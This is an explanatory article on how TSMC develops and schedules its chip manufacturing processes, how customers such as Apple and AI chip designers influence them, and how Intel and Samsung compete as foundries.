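# How TSMC sets its process roadmap, and what chip designers gain by influencing it

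## What does a contract chipmaker sell, and what is a process roadmap?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Its customers include chip designers such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD, which own no leading-edge chip factories, or "fabs", and pay TSMC to manufacture their designs. Such designers are called "fabless". Before TSMC opened in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 1987, most chip companies designed and manufactured their own products. A modern fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and few designers sell enough chips to keep one busy. A foundry keeps its fabs busy by combining orders from many customers. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC counted 534 customers and 12,682 different products.

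The arrangement requires trust, because a designer has to give TSMC the complete plan of its next product long before competitors see it. TSMC has promised since it opened never to compete with its customers, and it sells no chips under its own name. But it often serves customers that compete with each other. Nvidia and AMD, for example, both sell AI processors that TSMC makes. Because these designers don't own the factory, any manufacturing advantage has to come from their dealings with TSMC, such as an earlier start on a new process or a larger share of the output.

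### From design to finished package

To design Blackwell, a processor for AI data centers, for example, Nvidia's engineers describe the logic in a specialized programming language. Software then converts the description into a layout of billions of transistors, grouped into small standard blocks called cells, and the wires that connect them. The layout has to follow the process design kit (PDK), the set of rules, models and files that a foundry supplies for one particular process. The rules set limits such as how close together two wires may run, and the models predict how a transistor will behave at a given voltage. A layout drawn for one TSMC process won't work at Samsung, or on a different generation of TSMC's own technology, without extensive redesign.

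Foundries hand out early versions of the kit while they are still developing the process. For N3A, a 3-nanometer process for cars, TSMC offered early kits from 2023 and released version 1.0 in 2025, with production following in 2026. A designer that used the early kit could start roughly two years before one that waited for the finished version, but had to design against rules that could still change.

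Designers hand the finished layout to the foundry in a step called tape-out. The foundry uses the layout to make a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Machines project the patterns onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimeters across, and build up the circuit layer by layer over three months or more. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles called dies. One exposure can print at most about 858 square millimeters, an area known as the reticle limit. Blackwell needs more silicon than that, so Nvidia joins two dies, each close to the limit, and runs them as a single processor.

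Such a processor computes faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the problem by stacking memory chips and connecting each stack to the processor through a thousand or more parallel wires. These wires are too fine for a circuit board, so TSMC's packaging method CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", puts a thin layer called an interposer between the chips and the board. The processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on the interposer, and its dense wiring links them. The whole assembly is mounted on a substrate that connects it to the rest of the computer.

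TSMC sells CoWoS in three main forms. CoWoS-S uses an interposer of solid silicon, and CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of fine wiring. CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges in such layers only where the connections are densest, which allows larger packages. A larger interposer holds more computing and memory. At its April symposium, TSMC (2026) said it was producing CoWoS at 5.5 times the reticle limit, or about 4,700 square millimeters, and announced a version at 14 times the limit with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks.

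An AI chip needs three things that come off different production lines: logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a set of supply estimates from an AI research institute, identifies these as the main bottlenecks in AI chip production and finds that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. TSMC has most of the world's capacity for logic wafers at 3 and 5 nanometers and controls nearly all CoWoS packaging, while HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A shortage of any one delays the finished chip. Chips also use the three at different stages of production. At the end of September 2025, for example, Epoch AI counted some Blackwell chips that had used their logic wafers but not yet any packaging capacity or memory.

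### Yield, risk production and volume production

A foundry mostly sells processed wafers. Customers ordinarily pay for a wafer even if some of its chips don't work, so a designer's cost per working chip depends directly on the yield, the share of chips that work.

Yield depends heavily on die size. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall on the wafer at random, and the chance that a die escapes them all is

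Y = e^(−A·D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take an immature process with 0.5 defects per square centimeter, a round number for illustration. A phone processor of 1 square centimeter yields about 61%, which gives some 390 good chips from the 640 or so that fit on a wafer. An AI die of 8 square centimeters yields under 2%, or about one good chip from 65. Once the foundry has brought defects down to 0.1 per square centimeter, the phone chip's yield rises to 90% and the AI die's to 45%. Real designers of large chips do better than this, because they build in spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones. Still, the arithmetic explains a good deal about why phone processors have usually been the first products on a new process and large AI dies have come later.

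A new process goes through two stages of manufacture, risk production and volume production. In risk production, the foundry makes customers' early designs before it has finished proving the process, and the customers accept that the chips may fall short of expectations. Volume production is manufacture at commercial scale. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the October 2026 earnings call that its newest process, N2, had entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 and that N2's successor, A14, would begin risk production in 2027, a year before volume production (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese translation of the call).

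Revenue from a new process comes later than one might expect from its announcement. N2 made up 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third (TSMC quarterly results, 2026).

### Nodes, families and the roadmap

A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology, such as N3 or N2. The number was once roughly the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. Around the turn of the century, engineers found ways to improve transistors other than shrinking every part in step, and the number stopped matching the gate length, but the industry kept reducing it. On a "3-nanometer" chip, neighboring gates are more than 40 nanometers apart. As Nordqvist (2026) explains in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, the labels identify generations and do not describe the size of every feature.

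TSMC's own figures show that its process names are not physical measurements. The "A" in A14 stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer, so the step from N2 to A14 is nominally from 20 angstroms to 14. If those were lengths, twice as many transistors would fit in the same area, but TSMC promises an increase in logic density of only a little over 20%.

TSMC refines each major node into a family of related processes. Designers can often reuse much of their work when they move between processes in the same family, which costs far less than moving to a new family.

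| Family | Some members | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | N5, N5P, N4, N4P, N4X; Nvidia's 4N and 4NP | N4 is an enhanced N5; the "X" version is for the highest clock speeds; 4N and 4NP are versions for Nvidia |
| N3 | N3, N3E, N3P, N3X, N3C | N3E improves on N3, and N3P on N3E; N3C is a simpler and cheaper version |
| N2 | N2, N2P, N2U, A16 | N2P and N2U are refinements; A16 keeps N2's design rules and adds backside power delivery |
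| A14 | A14, A13, A12 | A13 shrinks A14's area by 6%; A12 adds backside power delivery to A14 |

Nvidia's 4N is easily confused with TSMC's N4, and both belong to the 5-nanometer family despite the 4 in their names. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* points out that TSMC counts revenue from N4 and N4P, and therefore from Nvidia's Blackwell, as 5-nanometer revenue. So Blackwell, the most sought-after AI chip of 2025, came from a family that had been in volume production since 2020. The change from N3 to N2 is larger than one would guess from the names, because TSMC altered the transistor itself. In N3 and its predecessors back to 16 nanometers, the gate wraps around three sides of an upright fin of silicon, a design called a FinFET. In N2, the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets on all sides, which gives it better control over the current.

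A process roadmap is a foundry's published list of upcoming nodes, with the promised gains and planned production date of each. TSMC presents additions to its roadmap every April at a customer symposium in Santa Clara, California. Designers need the roadmap because they have to choose a node years before they can buy wafers made on it. The dates can change. A16, for example, slipped from 2026 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026).

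### How foundries state a promised gain

When TSMC (2025) introduced A14, it promised up to 15% more speed than N2 at the same power, or up to 30% less power at the same speed, along with the gain in density. Nearly every entry on the roadmap follows this pattern. The two figures describe one improvement, which a designer can take as higher speed, lower power, or a mix of the two.

The power figure is larger than the speed figure because the power a circuit uses for switching rises in proportion to its clock frequency and to the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage as well. A designer who gives up the last few percent of speed therefore saves a disproportionate amount of power. This matters for AI because a data center with a fixed electricity supply could in principle run 43% more logic at the old speed if each chip used 30% less power (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43),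 whereas running the same number of chips faster would add at most 15%. The real gain would be smaller, since memory, networking and cooling also draw on the supply.

"Up to" also matters because the gain depends on the chip's design. The density figure for A14 covers logic alone, and on-chip memory has shrunk much more slowly than logic in recent generations, so a chip with a lot of memory gains less. In the material that the VLSI Symposium (2026), an engineering conference, released on TSMC's A16 paper, the comparison with N2P uses an ARM core, a general-purpose processor design. An AI accelerator, with its large arrays of multipliers, might do better or worse. A designer finds out by working with the PDK, which is one more reason to want it early.

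### Backside power delivery

In a conventional chip, all the wiring lies above the transistors, so power wires and signal wires share the same limited space. Each cell also has wide metal power rails along its top and bottom edges. Backside power delivery moves the power wiring to the other side of the silicon. The manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wires first, then flips the wafer over, thins it from the back until connections can reach the transistors, and adds the power wiring there.

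SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* shows that with the power rails gone from the front, the cells can be shorter, so more of them fit in the same area without finer printing. The current also takes a shorter, thicker path, so the chip loses less voltage. An AI processor that draws 1,000 watts at around 0.8 volts takes in more than 1,200 amperes, and at that current even a tiny resistance wastes a lot of power. A phone chip draws only a few watts, so it has much less to gain. TSMC calls its version Super Power Rail and aims the two nodes that have it, A16 and A12, at AI and other high-performance chips.

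The method adds manufacturing steps and cost, and it places the transistors between two stacks of wiring, which makes heat harder to remove. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* stresses that it also creates extra work for designers. A customer ordering phone chips can reasonably decide not to use it.

### TSMC's size, its sales and its competitors

TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025. Processes of 7 nanometers and smaller, which the company defines as advanced, brought in 74% of its wafer revenue that year. High-performance computing (HPC) accounted for 58% of total revenue and smartphones for 29%.

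The balance has since shifted further toward HPC, which supplied 68% of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones supplied 21%. Smartphone revenue grew 10% over the previous quarter, as Nordqvist notes, but the rest grew faster. The 3-nanometer family was the largest source of wafer revenue at 33%, followed by 5-nanometer at 28%, 7-nanometer at 10% and N2 at 8%. Together, these advanced processes made up 79% of wafer revenue.

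TSMC's "HPC" category covers more than AI. It includes chips for PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and base stations, so a laptop processor counts toward the same 68% as a Blackwell GPU. AI probably accounts for most of the rise of ten percentage points since 2025, given that TSMC expected PC sales to fall in 2026, but the published split does not separate AI from the rest of HPC.

Samsung and Intel are the other established manufacturers attempting contract work at the leading edge. Both also sell their own chips, so neither can promise, as TSMC does, not to compete with its customers. A designer of server processors that went to Intel would be giving its plans to a direct competitor, and Samsung sells phone processors as well as memory. Designers don't choose a manufacturer on technology alone. Intel's 18A process, which TechInsights' *Grid Carbon Beats Process Complexity* (2026) compares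 with TSMC's 2-nanometer process, already has backside power delivery, which TSMC's customers won't get until A16. Although Samsung competes with TSMC for foundry orders, it also makes some of the HBM that goes into TSMC's packages.

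## How does TSMC decide which process to develop, and when?

TSMC starts work on a node years before its customers have designed the chips that will use it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity for it and raising production to high volume now takes five to seven years. TSMC plans volume production of A14 for 2028, so work on it must have started somewhere between 2021 and 2024, depending on how much of the ramp-up Wei included. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so TSMC began developing the process it will be selling to AI companies at the end of the decade around the start of the AI boom, and possibly before it.

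TSMC can take its large customers' plans into account when it decides. Those customers also plan years ahead, and Wei said that TSMC has a very good idea of their product roadmaps and production plans. It is harder to establish how TSMC weighs those plans against its own research and costs, because it publishes the stages and dates of its development work but not the discussions behind them. Outsiders have to infer much of the customers' role from how chip development generally works.

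### From research to a working recipe

TSMC's earliest work on a process is exploratory. The company spent about NT$246 billion (roughly $8 billion) on research and development in 2025, or 6.5% of its revenue. Some of that money goes to materials and devices that TSMC says may be ten years or more from use. In 2025, its researchers presented transistors made from carbon nanotubes and from semiconductors a few atoms thick. Chip designers can read the conference papers, but they can't yet design chips with these transistors.

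As a node comes closer, TSMC chooses the type of transistor, how to supply it with power, and rough targets for speed, power and density. These choices are hard to reverse because most later work builds on them. For A14, TSMC chose a second generation of the nanosheet transistors in N2 and kept the power wiring on the front of the wafer. At this stage, a large customer can tell TSMC that its phones will need lower power, or that its AI chips will need more current. It can't yet check whether a proposed process would meet those needs, because there are few real transistors to measure and no reliable models of them.

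A manufacturing process is a recipe of a thousand or more steps. Engineers first set up a "baseline", a version of the recipe that consistently produces working transistors. Then they track down the causes of defects one by one, which the industry calls yield learning. In 2025, TSMC was doing both for its A14 process and was also working to reduce the electrical resistance and capacitance of the transistors and wires.

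Foundries measure progress by building test chips full of SRAM, the memory that sits on a processor next to the logic. SRAM packs transistors about as tightly as the process allows, and every bit has an address, so engineers can see exactly where a chip has failed. In July 2026, Wei reported that an A14 test chip, which TSMC had designed to resemble a real product, had reached close to 90% "device performance", presumably measured against the target for volume production. The chip's 256-megabit SRAM had a yield close to 90%.

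The process is further from completion than the second figure suggests. At the usual six transistors per bit, the array has about 1.6 billion transistors, but it takes up only a few square millimeters. A chip with ten times the area, which is still smaller than a phone processor, works only if all ten array-sized areas are free of defects. If defects fall at random, its yield would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that yield to 80%, TSMC would have to cut defects per unit of area to about a fifth of the current level. It has until 2028, and Wei described the work as on track.

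### Early kits, test chips and co-optimization

Customers first get access to a process through an early version of the PDK. By convention, versions numbered below 1.0 are provisional. The first may be based almost entirely on simulated transistors, and later versions replace the simulations with measurements from wafers.

The general catalogs of PDKs and ready-made circuit blocks described in TSMC's annual report for 2025 stopped at A16. Yet by July 2026, customers were already taping out A14 designs, ahead of schedule according to Wei. The report gives no dates for A14's kits, but those customers must have been working from early kits for some time, perhaps while A14 was still missing from the catalogs. TSMC didn't name the customers. With volume production two years away, many of the designs were probably test chips.

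A customer uses a test chip to try out pieces of a future product, such as a processor core, a block of memory or a high-speed link. Several customers can share one wafer to split the cost of the masks. The customer then compares the measured speed and power with the PDK's predictions. If they differ, TSMC can correct the model, and if the transistor itself falls short, TSMC may still be able to change the process.

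Outside suppliers have to prepare as well. Most designers license standard circuit blocks, called IP, which the suppliers must redraw for a new process family and show to work in manufactured silicon. Software companies adapt their design tools, and TSMC checks that the tools follow its rules. TSMC then publishes "reference flows", tested sequences of design steps that customers can copy. In 2025, about two years before planned volume production, it released flows for A16, including one for moving analog circuits from N2 to A16.

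Design-technology co-optimization (DTCO), which continues throughout, means adjusting the process and the circuits together instead of finishing the process first and then fitting the circuits to it. For example, engineers measure the height of a standard cell in "tracks", the horizontal lanes available for wires. Cutting a cell from six tracks to five reduces its area by a sixth without any finer printing. But fewer wires can then pass through the cell, so in crowded parts of the chip the layout software may have to space cells further apart, which loses some of the saved area. A shorter cell also has less width for its transistors, so it carries less current and switches more slowly.

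Engineers have to lay out real circuits under several versions of the design rules and compare the results, because they can't work out the best compromise from the transistor alone. The choice of trial circuit matters because rules tuned on a phone processor core, for example, will tend to suit phone processors. A customer that supplies the core and has engineers to spare for the work can therefore influence the process without asking for a specific feature. TSMC can reduce the need for compromise by offering cells of different heights that a designer can mix on one chip, which it has done since N2 under the name NanoFlex.

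### From version 1.0 to volume production

Once TSMC releases version 1.0 of the PDK, designers can rely on its rules for a product. TSMC can keep improving yield and adjusting individual process steps as long as finished layouts still work. It can't easily change wire spacing or cell shape, because every customer that had already started would have to redo its layout and perhaps its masks. A designer that wants something different at this point usually has to wait for the next process in the family.

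A13 is one such later member. TSMC makes it by printing A14 layouts at 97% of their original length and width, which reduces a chip's area by about 6%. A13 is compatible with A14's design rules, so customers can reuse their A14 circuit blocks. N2U similarly improves the N2 family through further DTCO.

Risk production of A14 will start in 2027. Customers will then find problems that test chips missed, and a serious one can still delay a product or force a correction, but by then it will be too late for customers to help choose what kind of process A14 is. According to 张's translation of the October 2026 call, Wei said that TSMC had begun preparing capacity for A14 and that more customers were taking part in its development than had for N2 at the same stage.

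The dates TSMC has published for A14 run as follows:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | TSMC announces A14, with production planned for 2028 |
| 2025 | Baseline setup and yield learning |
| July 2026 | Test chip near 90% on both measures; customer tape-outs under way |
| October 2026 | Capacity preparation has begun |
| 2027 | Risk production |
| 2028 | Volume production |

A chip designer has the most room to change a process in the early years, when it has the least data about how the process will perform. By the time it can measure a good test chip, it can mostly just decide whether to use the process and ask for corrections. Switching to another foundry at that point is also slow. Wei estimated that a designer needs about five years to learn the new technology, prove it on test chips and prepare capacity with the foundry.

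### Two tracks to 2029

TSMC presented its current roadmap in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) describes it as two tracks. Phones, laptops and other client devices get a new node every year, while AI and other high-performance chips get one every two years.

| Node | Mainly for | Promised gain | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2U | Phones and client devices | 3–4% faster or 8–10% less power than N2P | 2027 or 2028 |
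| A14 | Phones and client devices, also HPC | 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power than N2 | 2028 |
| A13 | Phones and client devices | 6% less area than A14 | 2029 |
| N2X | HPC | About 10% faster than N2P | 2027 |
| A16 | AI and HPC | 8–10% faster or 15–20% less power than N2P | 2027 |
| A12 | AI and HPC | Better than A16, no figures yet | 2029 |

Tom's Hardware gives both 2027 and 2028 for N2U, and the yearly pattern holds strictly only if the earlier date is right. TSMC lists A16 under 2027 because it dates nodes by when customers' products reach volume production, and TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said the timing depended on the customers.

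Phone makers release new models every year, Apple most regularly, and sell them in huge numbers at prices that leave limited room for a more expensive chip. A small yearly gain is useful to them if it adds little cost and doesn't require a complete redesign. According to Tom's Hardware, a move to A14 requires new tools, circuit blocks and design methods, whereas A13 needs almost no redesign. A company could also put a high-end N2P design into production in 2027 and then reuse its blocks for a mid-range chip on N2U.

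Wafer price matters less for an AI chip, because wafers account for only a small part of the price of a processor that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. AI chip designers are therefore willing to pay for backside power delivery, which would do little for a phone. But moving the power wiring also means reworking the design, which might be worthwhile for 15–20% less power but not for a 3% gain, so fewer, larger process improvements suit these designers better.

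TSMC recognized this difference before the AI boom, and in 2021 it introduced N4X, its first process aimed specifically at high-performance computing (HPC). It now organizes its technology into separate "platforms" for phones, HPC and three other markets because, it says, customers increasingly start from the product they want to build. In 2026, the AI track gained its own sequence of nodes with a different power scheme, whereas earlier "X" versions mainly pushed a shared process to higher clock speeds.

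The two tracks still share most of their development, since A16 builds on N2 and A12 on A14. TSMC must finish A14, which Tom's Hardware assigns to phones and client devices, before it can offer A12 in 2029. The tracks' customers also overlap. Wei reported strong interest in A14 for both smartphones and AI, and some AI chip designers may prefer to use it in 2028 rather than wait a year for A12.

### What physics, equipment and cost rule out

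Physical limits, such as the resistance of wires, restrict how fast and dense a process TSMC can develop, whatever its customers ask for. Halving both the width and the height of a copper wire cuts its cross-section to a quarter, which quadruples its resistance per unit of length. In very thin wires the resistance rises even faster, because electrons scatter off the sides. The added resistance slows signals, which cancels some of the gain from better transistors. This is one reason TSMC is working on resistance in A14 and researching new wiring materials for later nodes.

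The equipment sets another limit. Foundries print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using scanners that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, is roughly

R = k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect) and k₁ a factor that depends on the printing technique. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. With k₁ at 0.32, today's standard scanners, which have an aperture of 0.33, can print a half-pitch of about 13 nanometers. ASML's newer "High-NA" scanners have an aperture of 0.55 and get down to about 8.

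A foundry without High-NA can still print finer patterns by splitting a layer between two masks and exposing the wafer twice. That adds steps and requires very precise alignment, but each High-NA scanner costs several hundred million dollars, so the choice depends largely on cost. In April 2026 TSMC said that none of its nodes through 2029 would need High-NA. Zhang credited the research team with finding ways to keep shrinking chip features without it and called High-NA "very, very expensive".

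High-NA has a further drawback for designers of large AI chips. With today's six-inch masks, it prints only about 429 square millimeters in one exposure, half the usual area. Each of the two dies in Nvidia's Blackwell is close to twice that size. Intel, an early adopter of High-NA, offers customers two ways around the problem, both of which make more work for the designer. They can arrange the chip to fit the smaller area, or use Intel's design kits for "stitching", in which two exposures meet in the middle of a die.

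TSMC began developing High-NA lithography in 2025, and in September 2026 ASML (2026) announced that TSMC intended to use it in high-volume manufacturing from 2030. The two companies also started an initiative to move the industry to 12-inch masks, which would remove the need for stitching. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and to use the masks in production by 2033. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 or A11 as the most likely first node. When an analyst suggested in October that TSMC was falling behind, Wei replied that adopting High-NA later was no disadvantage, and that by 2030 the technology would be mature and its cost suitable for volume production.

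He might be wrong. Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026) recalls that Intel once made a similar choice, staying with older lithography while TSMC adopted the first generation of EUV, and lost its lead. Intel doesn't want to repeat that. By July 2026 it was shipping some laptop processors with High-NA layers, at yields that matched those of the older machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). But Intel qualified those layers on both kinds of scanner. The result is good evidence that High-NA works in a factory, though not that it is cheaper or that Intel's chips needed it. TSMC's A14 test results, achieved without High-NA, are some evidence that TSMC can wait to adopt it, at least for that node.

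Customers influence this decision only indirectly. Chip designers care about speed, power, density and price. Apart from the smaller exposure area, they have little reason to care which scanner TSMC uses to achieve them.

### Intel's condition for 14A

TSMC develops its main nodes expecting many customers to use them, and it has not announced that any particular customer must sign up first. Intel took a different position in July 2025 on 14A, its planned successor to 18A and a direct rival to TSMC's A14. It told investors in a quarterly filing that 14A might not be economical without a significant external customer and progress on important customer milestones. Tom's Hardware's *Intel might cancel 14A process node development* quotes the filing as saying that, in that case, "we may pause or discontinue our pursuit of Intel 14A" and the nodes after it. Intel also said in the filing that it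 had so far been "unsuccessful" in winning any significant outside foundry customer, as CRN's *Intel’s Earnings Bombshell* reported. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said he was confident that Intel would not end up canceling 14A.

This warning is partly legal caution, since companies have to tell investors about serious risks, but it also reflects a real economic problem. TSMC can spread the cost of a node over phone chips, AI processors and the other chips its customers design. Intel was relying mainly on its own processors to cover the cost of 14A, and it had concluded that they might not be enough. One large outside order could therefore have decided whether 14A would exist. No customer is publicly known to have had that much influence over a process at TSMC.

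Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, reports that Intel went ahead a year later, committing in the second quarter of 2026 to volume production of 14A in 2028. Intel cited progress with customers and demand from its own product groups. Risk production for its own chips is due in the second half of 2027. If both companies keep to their plans, Intel's 14A and TSMC's A14 will arrive in the same year.

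It remains unclear how far outside customers have met the original condition. In November 2026, Tan announced Intel's first external customer for 18A. The customer is unnamed and will use 18A-P, a refinement of the older node, so the contract doesn't by itself pay for 14A (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). In early December, Intel's finance chief said that some foundry customers were considering buying Intel shares or paying in advance to secure future capacity (Shilov, 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*). He added that Intel did not need to raise money.

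## What did Apple gain and give as TSMC's first customer for new processes?

Unlike Intel with 14A, TSMC has not publicly made a node depend on one customer's order. It came closest to relying on a single customer in the early 2010s, when it borrowed billions of dollars to build 20-nanometer capacity for Apple. Outsiders know this deal unusually well because both men who negotiated it have talked about it. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, gave a long account in Acquired's podcast interview *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025). Jeff Williams, who later became Apple's chief operating officer, told a shorter version at TSMC's 30th anniversary, which MacRumors' *Apple's Jeff Williams Speaks About Artificial Intelligence and More* (2017) transcribed. The contracts are still secret and Chang was speaking more than a decade later, so it helps to compare his account with what TSMC announced at the time.

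### Why Apple needed a new manufacturer

Intel had an early chance to supply the iPhone's chip. Paul Otellini, then its chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Engadget (2013) that Apple wanted a particular chip at a fixed price below Intel's forecast cost, so he couldn't see how to profit from it. The forecast turned out to be wrong, and the volume was 100 times what anyone had expected. *Paul Otellini's Intel* (Stratechery) identifies the chip as an XScale, one of Intel's own ARM-based processors. If so, Intel turned down a product sale rather than foundry work.

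Apple at first bought its processors from Samsung. About 18 months after the iPhone came out, Samsung started selling smartphones too, and the two companies later went to court. Apple had meanwhile decided to design its own processors, and in 2008 it bought P.A. Semi, a small chip company, for $278 million. Samsung still manufactured the first of Apple's designs, the A4 of 2010, so Apple was sending its plans to a direct competitor. While looking for another manufacturer, Apple considered GlobalFoundries and even building its own fabs, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

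### The 20-nanometer deal

In late 2010, Williams and Terry Gou came to dinner at Chang's home in Taipei. Gou, a relative of Chang's wife, had founded Foxconn, which assembles iPhones. Chang assumed that Apple would want the 28-nanometer process, which was almost in production, but Williams asked for 20-nanometer. Williams also said that Apple would let TSMC earn a 40% gross margin, meaning that 40% of the price would be left after manufacturing costs. He seemed to think this was generous. Chang didn't respond, because TSMC was already earning 45% and he was aiming for 50%.

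Chang calls the 20-nanometer process a "detour". He says that TSMC would otherwise have gone straight from 28 nanometers to 16, and that it didn't have enough researchers to develop two nodes at once. His account doesn't quite fit TSMC's announcements. In April 2010, months before the dinner, TSMC (2010) had already named 20 nanometers as its next node and planned risk production for the second half of 2012, so Apple did not put the process on the roadmap.

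More likely, Apple's interest persuaded TSMC to build 20 nanometers on a large scale and to put it ahead of 16. Much closer to the events, in TSMC's *Q2 FY2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014), Chang similarly said that TSMC had developed 20 nanometers first because of "special market opportunities" and had therefore started late on 16. TSMC's *Technology Leadership*, part of its annual report for 2012, confirms that development of the 16-nanometer process began only that year. TSMC reused much of its work on 20 nanometers for 16.

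Apple also wanted more capacity than TSMC felt it could pay for. TSMC had just raised its yearly capital spending from around $2.5 billion to almost $6 billion, mainly for 28 nanometers, without counting on any orders from Apple. Chang decided to accept half the volume. C.C. Wei, who then ran business development, took this news to Apple's purchasing staff, who told him he must be crazy. Williams was calmer when Chang went to see him in California, and suggested only that TSMC stop paying its dividend to free up cash. Chang refused because he thought many shareholders would sell, and TSMC issued bonds instead.

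In February 2011, Williams asked for a two-month pause because Intel had approached Tim Cook, who would become Apple's chief executive that August. When Chang visited Cook a month later, Cook told him over lunch not to worry because "Intel just does not know how to be a foundry". Chang took this to mean that Intel wasn't used to dealing politely with every customer request, including the irrational ones. This account comes from the side that won the business, but Intel's later difficulty finding foundry customers makes it easier to believe.

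Williams said in 2017 that TSMC had invested $9 billion and put 6,000 people to work around the clock to get a fab in Tainan running in 11 months. Taipei Times (2017) noted that he didn't specify which iPhone he meant. The $10 billion figure often given in accounts of the deal comes from Chang's interviewers and from SemiAnalysis. Both figures refer to TSMC's own spending, not payments from Apple. For comparison, TSMC's total capital spending in 2013 was a little under $10 billion, on revenue of $20 billion.

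TSMC was willing to take this risk but not to give up control of its factories. MacTech's *TSMC turns down investment bids by Apple, Qualcomm* (2012) summarizes a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Apple and Qualcomm had each offered more than $1 billion for production reserved for their own chips. TSMC's finance chief, Lora Ho, said that the company wanted to keep control of its plants and didn't need the cash. TSMC later accepted a deposit of NT$30 billion, a little under $1 billion, from an unnamed customer, according to its *Q4 2014 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2015). On that call, Chang said that TSMC, unlike foundries that build on speculation, builds capacity "when we know that it's already sold".

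### The A8, and an order lost to Samsung

The first result was the A8, the processor in the iPhone 6 of September 2014. TSMC began shipping 20-nanometer wafers in volume that June. The process accounted for 9% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter and 21% in the fourth, the fastest ramp in the company's history. TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2014 doesn't name Apple, but it says TSMC used the process to make the processor for the year's best-selling smartphones.

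By then, TSMC knew that it had lost part of Apple's next order. Samsung had skipped 20 nanometers and gone straight to a process it called 14 nanometers, the equivalent of TSMC's 16, and it finished first. Chang was shocked to hear that Apple had given Samsung its first orders for this generation. TSMC had planned to convert 80–90% of its 20-nanometer equipment to 16 nanometers and was counting on Apple's orders to keep that equipment in use. Chang emailed Williams, who flew to Taiwan the following week and promised that Apple would buy everything it needed from TSMC once TSMC's process was ready, which took about another six months.

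In July 2014, Chang warned investors that TSMC would have a smaller share of the new generation than a "major competitor" in 2015 but would take the lead in 2016. Electronics360's *TSMC to Fall Behind Rivals in FinFET Market Share* (2014) reported that observers took the competitor to be Samsung. Chang could predict this because customers start working with a foundry about two years before volume delivery. He considered the contest over 16 nanometers finished and was spending his time on 10 nanometers.

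Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Samsung got more than 60% of Apple's order in 2015. Chang says that most of Apple's 16-nanometer business went to TSMC. Both could be right if Samsung made more of the chips in the first year and TSMC made more over the life of the process. Either way, Apple had encouraged TSMC to build a process that delayed the next one, and then bought chips of the next generation from a competitor. A large customer's promised orders can justify building a fab, but a fab lasts much longer than one phone model, and TSMC had no guarantee that Apple would stay.

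### InFO packaging

Apple gave TSMC all its main processor orders from 2016. Kundojjala and colleagues think that a packaging method called InFO ("integrated fan-out") was pivotal in Apple's decision to leave Samsung. A conventional phone processor sits on a substrate, a small circuit board. With InFO, TSMC sets the die in a molded disc and builds thin layers of wiring directly over it. The wiring fans out past the edges of the die, which leaves room for all the connections without a substrate. Memory goes on top. The package is thinner and sheds heat more easily, and both matter in a phone.

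SemiAnalysis says that Apple funded the development of InFO, TSMC's fan-out packaging, in 2016. That date looks too late, because TSMC was already working on fan-out packaging in 2012 and told investors in January 2015 that it had qualified the first generation and was building a pilot line. Apple's orders more plausibly paid for large-scale production and later versions. SemiAnalysis estimates that InFO revenue grew from $1.8 billion in 2018 to over $3.5 billion in 2024, all of it from Apple's chips.

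The study also credits InFO with creating the packaging industry that AI chips now depend on, which is partly true. TSMC qualified CoWoS in 2012, well before Apple used InFO, but the fine wiring layers in the newer CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L are based on InFO technology. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, so it benefits from manufacturing experience that TSMC gained largely on iPhone chips.

### What each company gave the other

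Apple probably helped TSMC most by being predictable. It releases a new iPhone every year and sells roughly 200 million phones annually, and Kundojjala and colleagues say that TSMC knew Apple's orders three years in advance. They estimate that Apple's yearly spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, or from 9% of TSMC's revenue to 20%, after a peak of 25%. The 2014 estimate is consistent with revenue from the 20-nanometer process, for which Apple was the main customer. That process brought in about 9% of TSMC's wafer revenue that year, which comes to a little over $2 billion based on total revenue of $25 billion.

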